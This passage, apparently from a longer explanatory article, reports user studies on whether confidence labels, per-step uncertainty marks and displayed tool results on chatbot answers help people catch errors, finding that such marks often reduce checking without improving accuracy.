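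Confidence labels changed people's accuracy ratings only slightly. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Answers labelled high confidence received an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and those labelled low confidence received 3.62. Participants were also poor at spotting errors themselves. Across the whole experiment, correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, about the same difference as between the high and low confidence labels.

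Users can also misunderstand a label. In the interviews, one participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already "double-checked" the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A check mark is even more likely to be read that way. Solatorio warns that users may think it covers the whole statement, when it covers only the number.

More detailed marks can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. Without marks, participants opened a link in 55.7% of cases. Showing the model's uncertainty for each step of its reasoning reduced this to 31.8% and also reduced web searches. Marks on individual words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Neither kind made people's answers more accurate.

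The steps appeared in an interactive diagram, so the diagram, rather than the uncertainty scores, may have caused some of the drop in link clicks. The model also generated the scores itself, and it can assign low uncertainty to wrong answers. Comparing answers with a tool log should give better warnings, but the study by Villavicencio and colleagues is a good reason to test whether users check less when an interface appears to have done the checking for them.

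Showing the tool result avoids some of these problems, because the user doesn't have to interpret a score or open a link. Warren's interviewees preferred excerpts from sources to plain links because excerpts took less effort to check. In the shop, the software could put the database row for the North directly under the sentence that misstates its sales, along with the note about the East. If the alarm was false, the added text would only take up a little space on the manager's screen.

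Readers still have to compare the sentence with the row, and the links in SymGen's basketball summaries didn't make people better at that.
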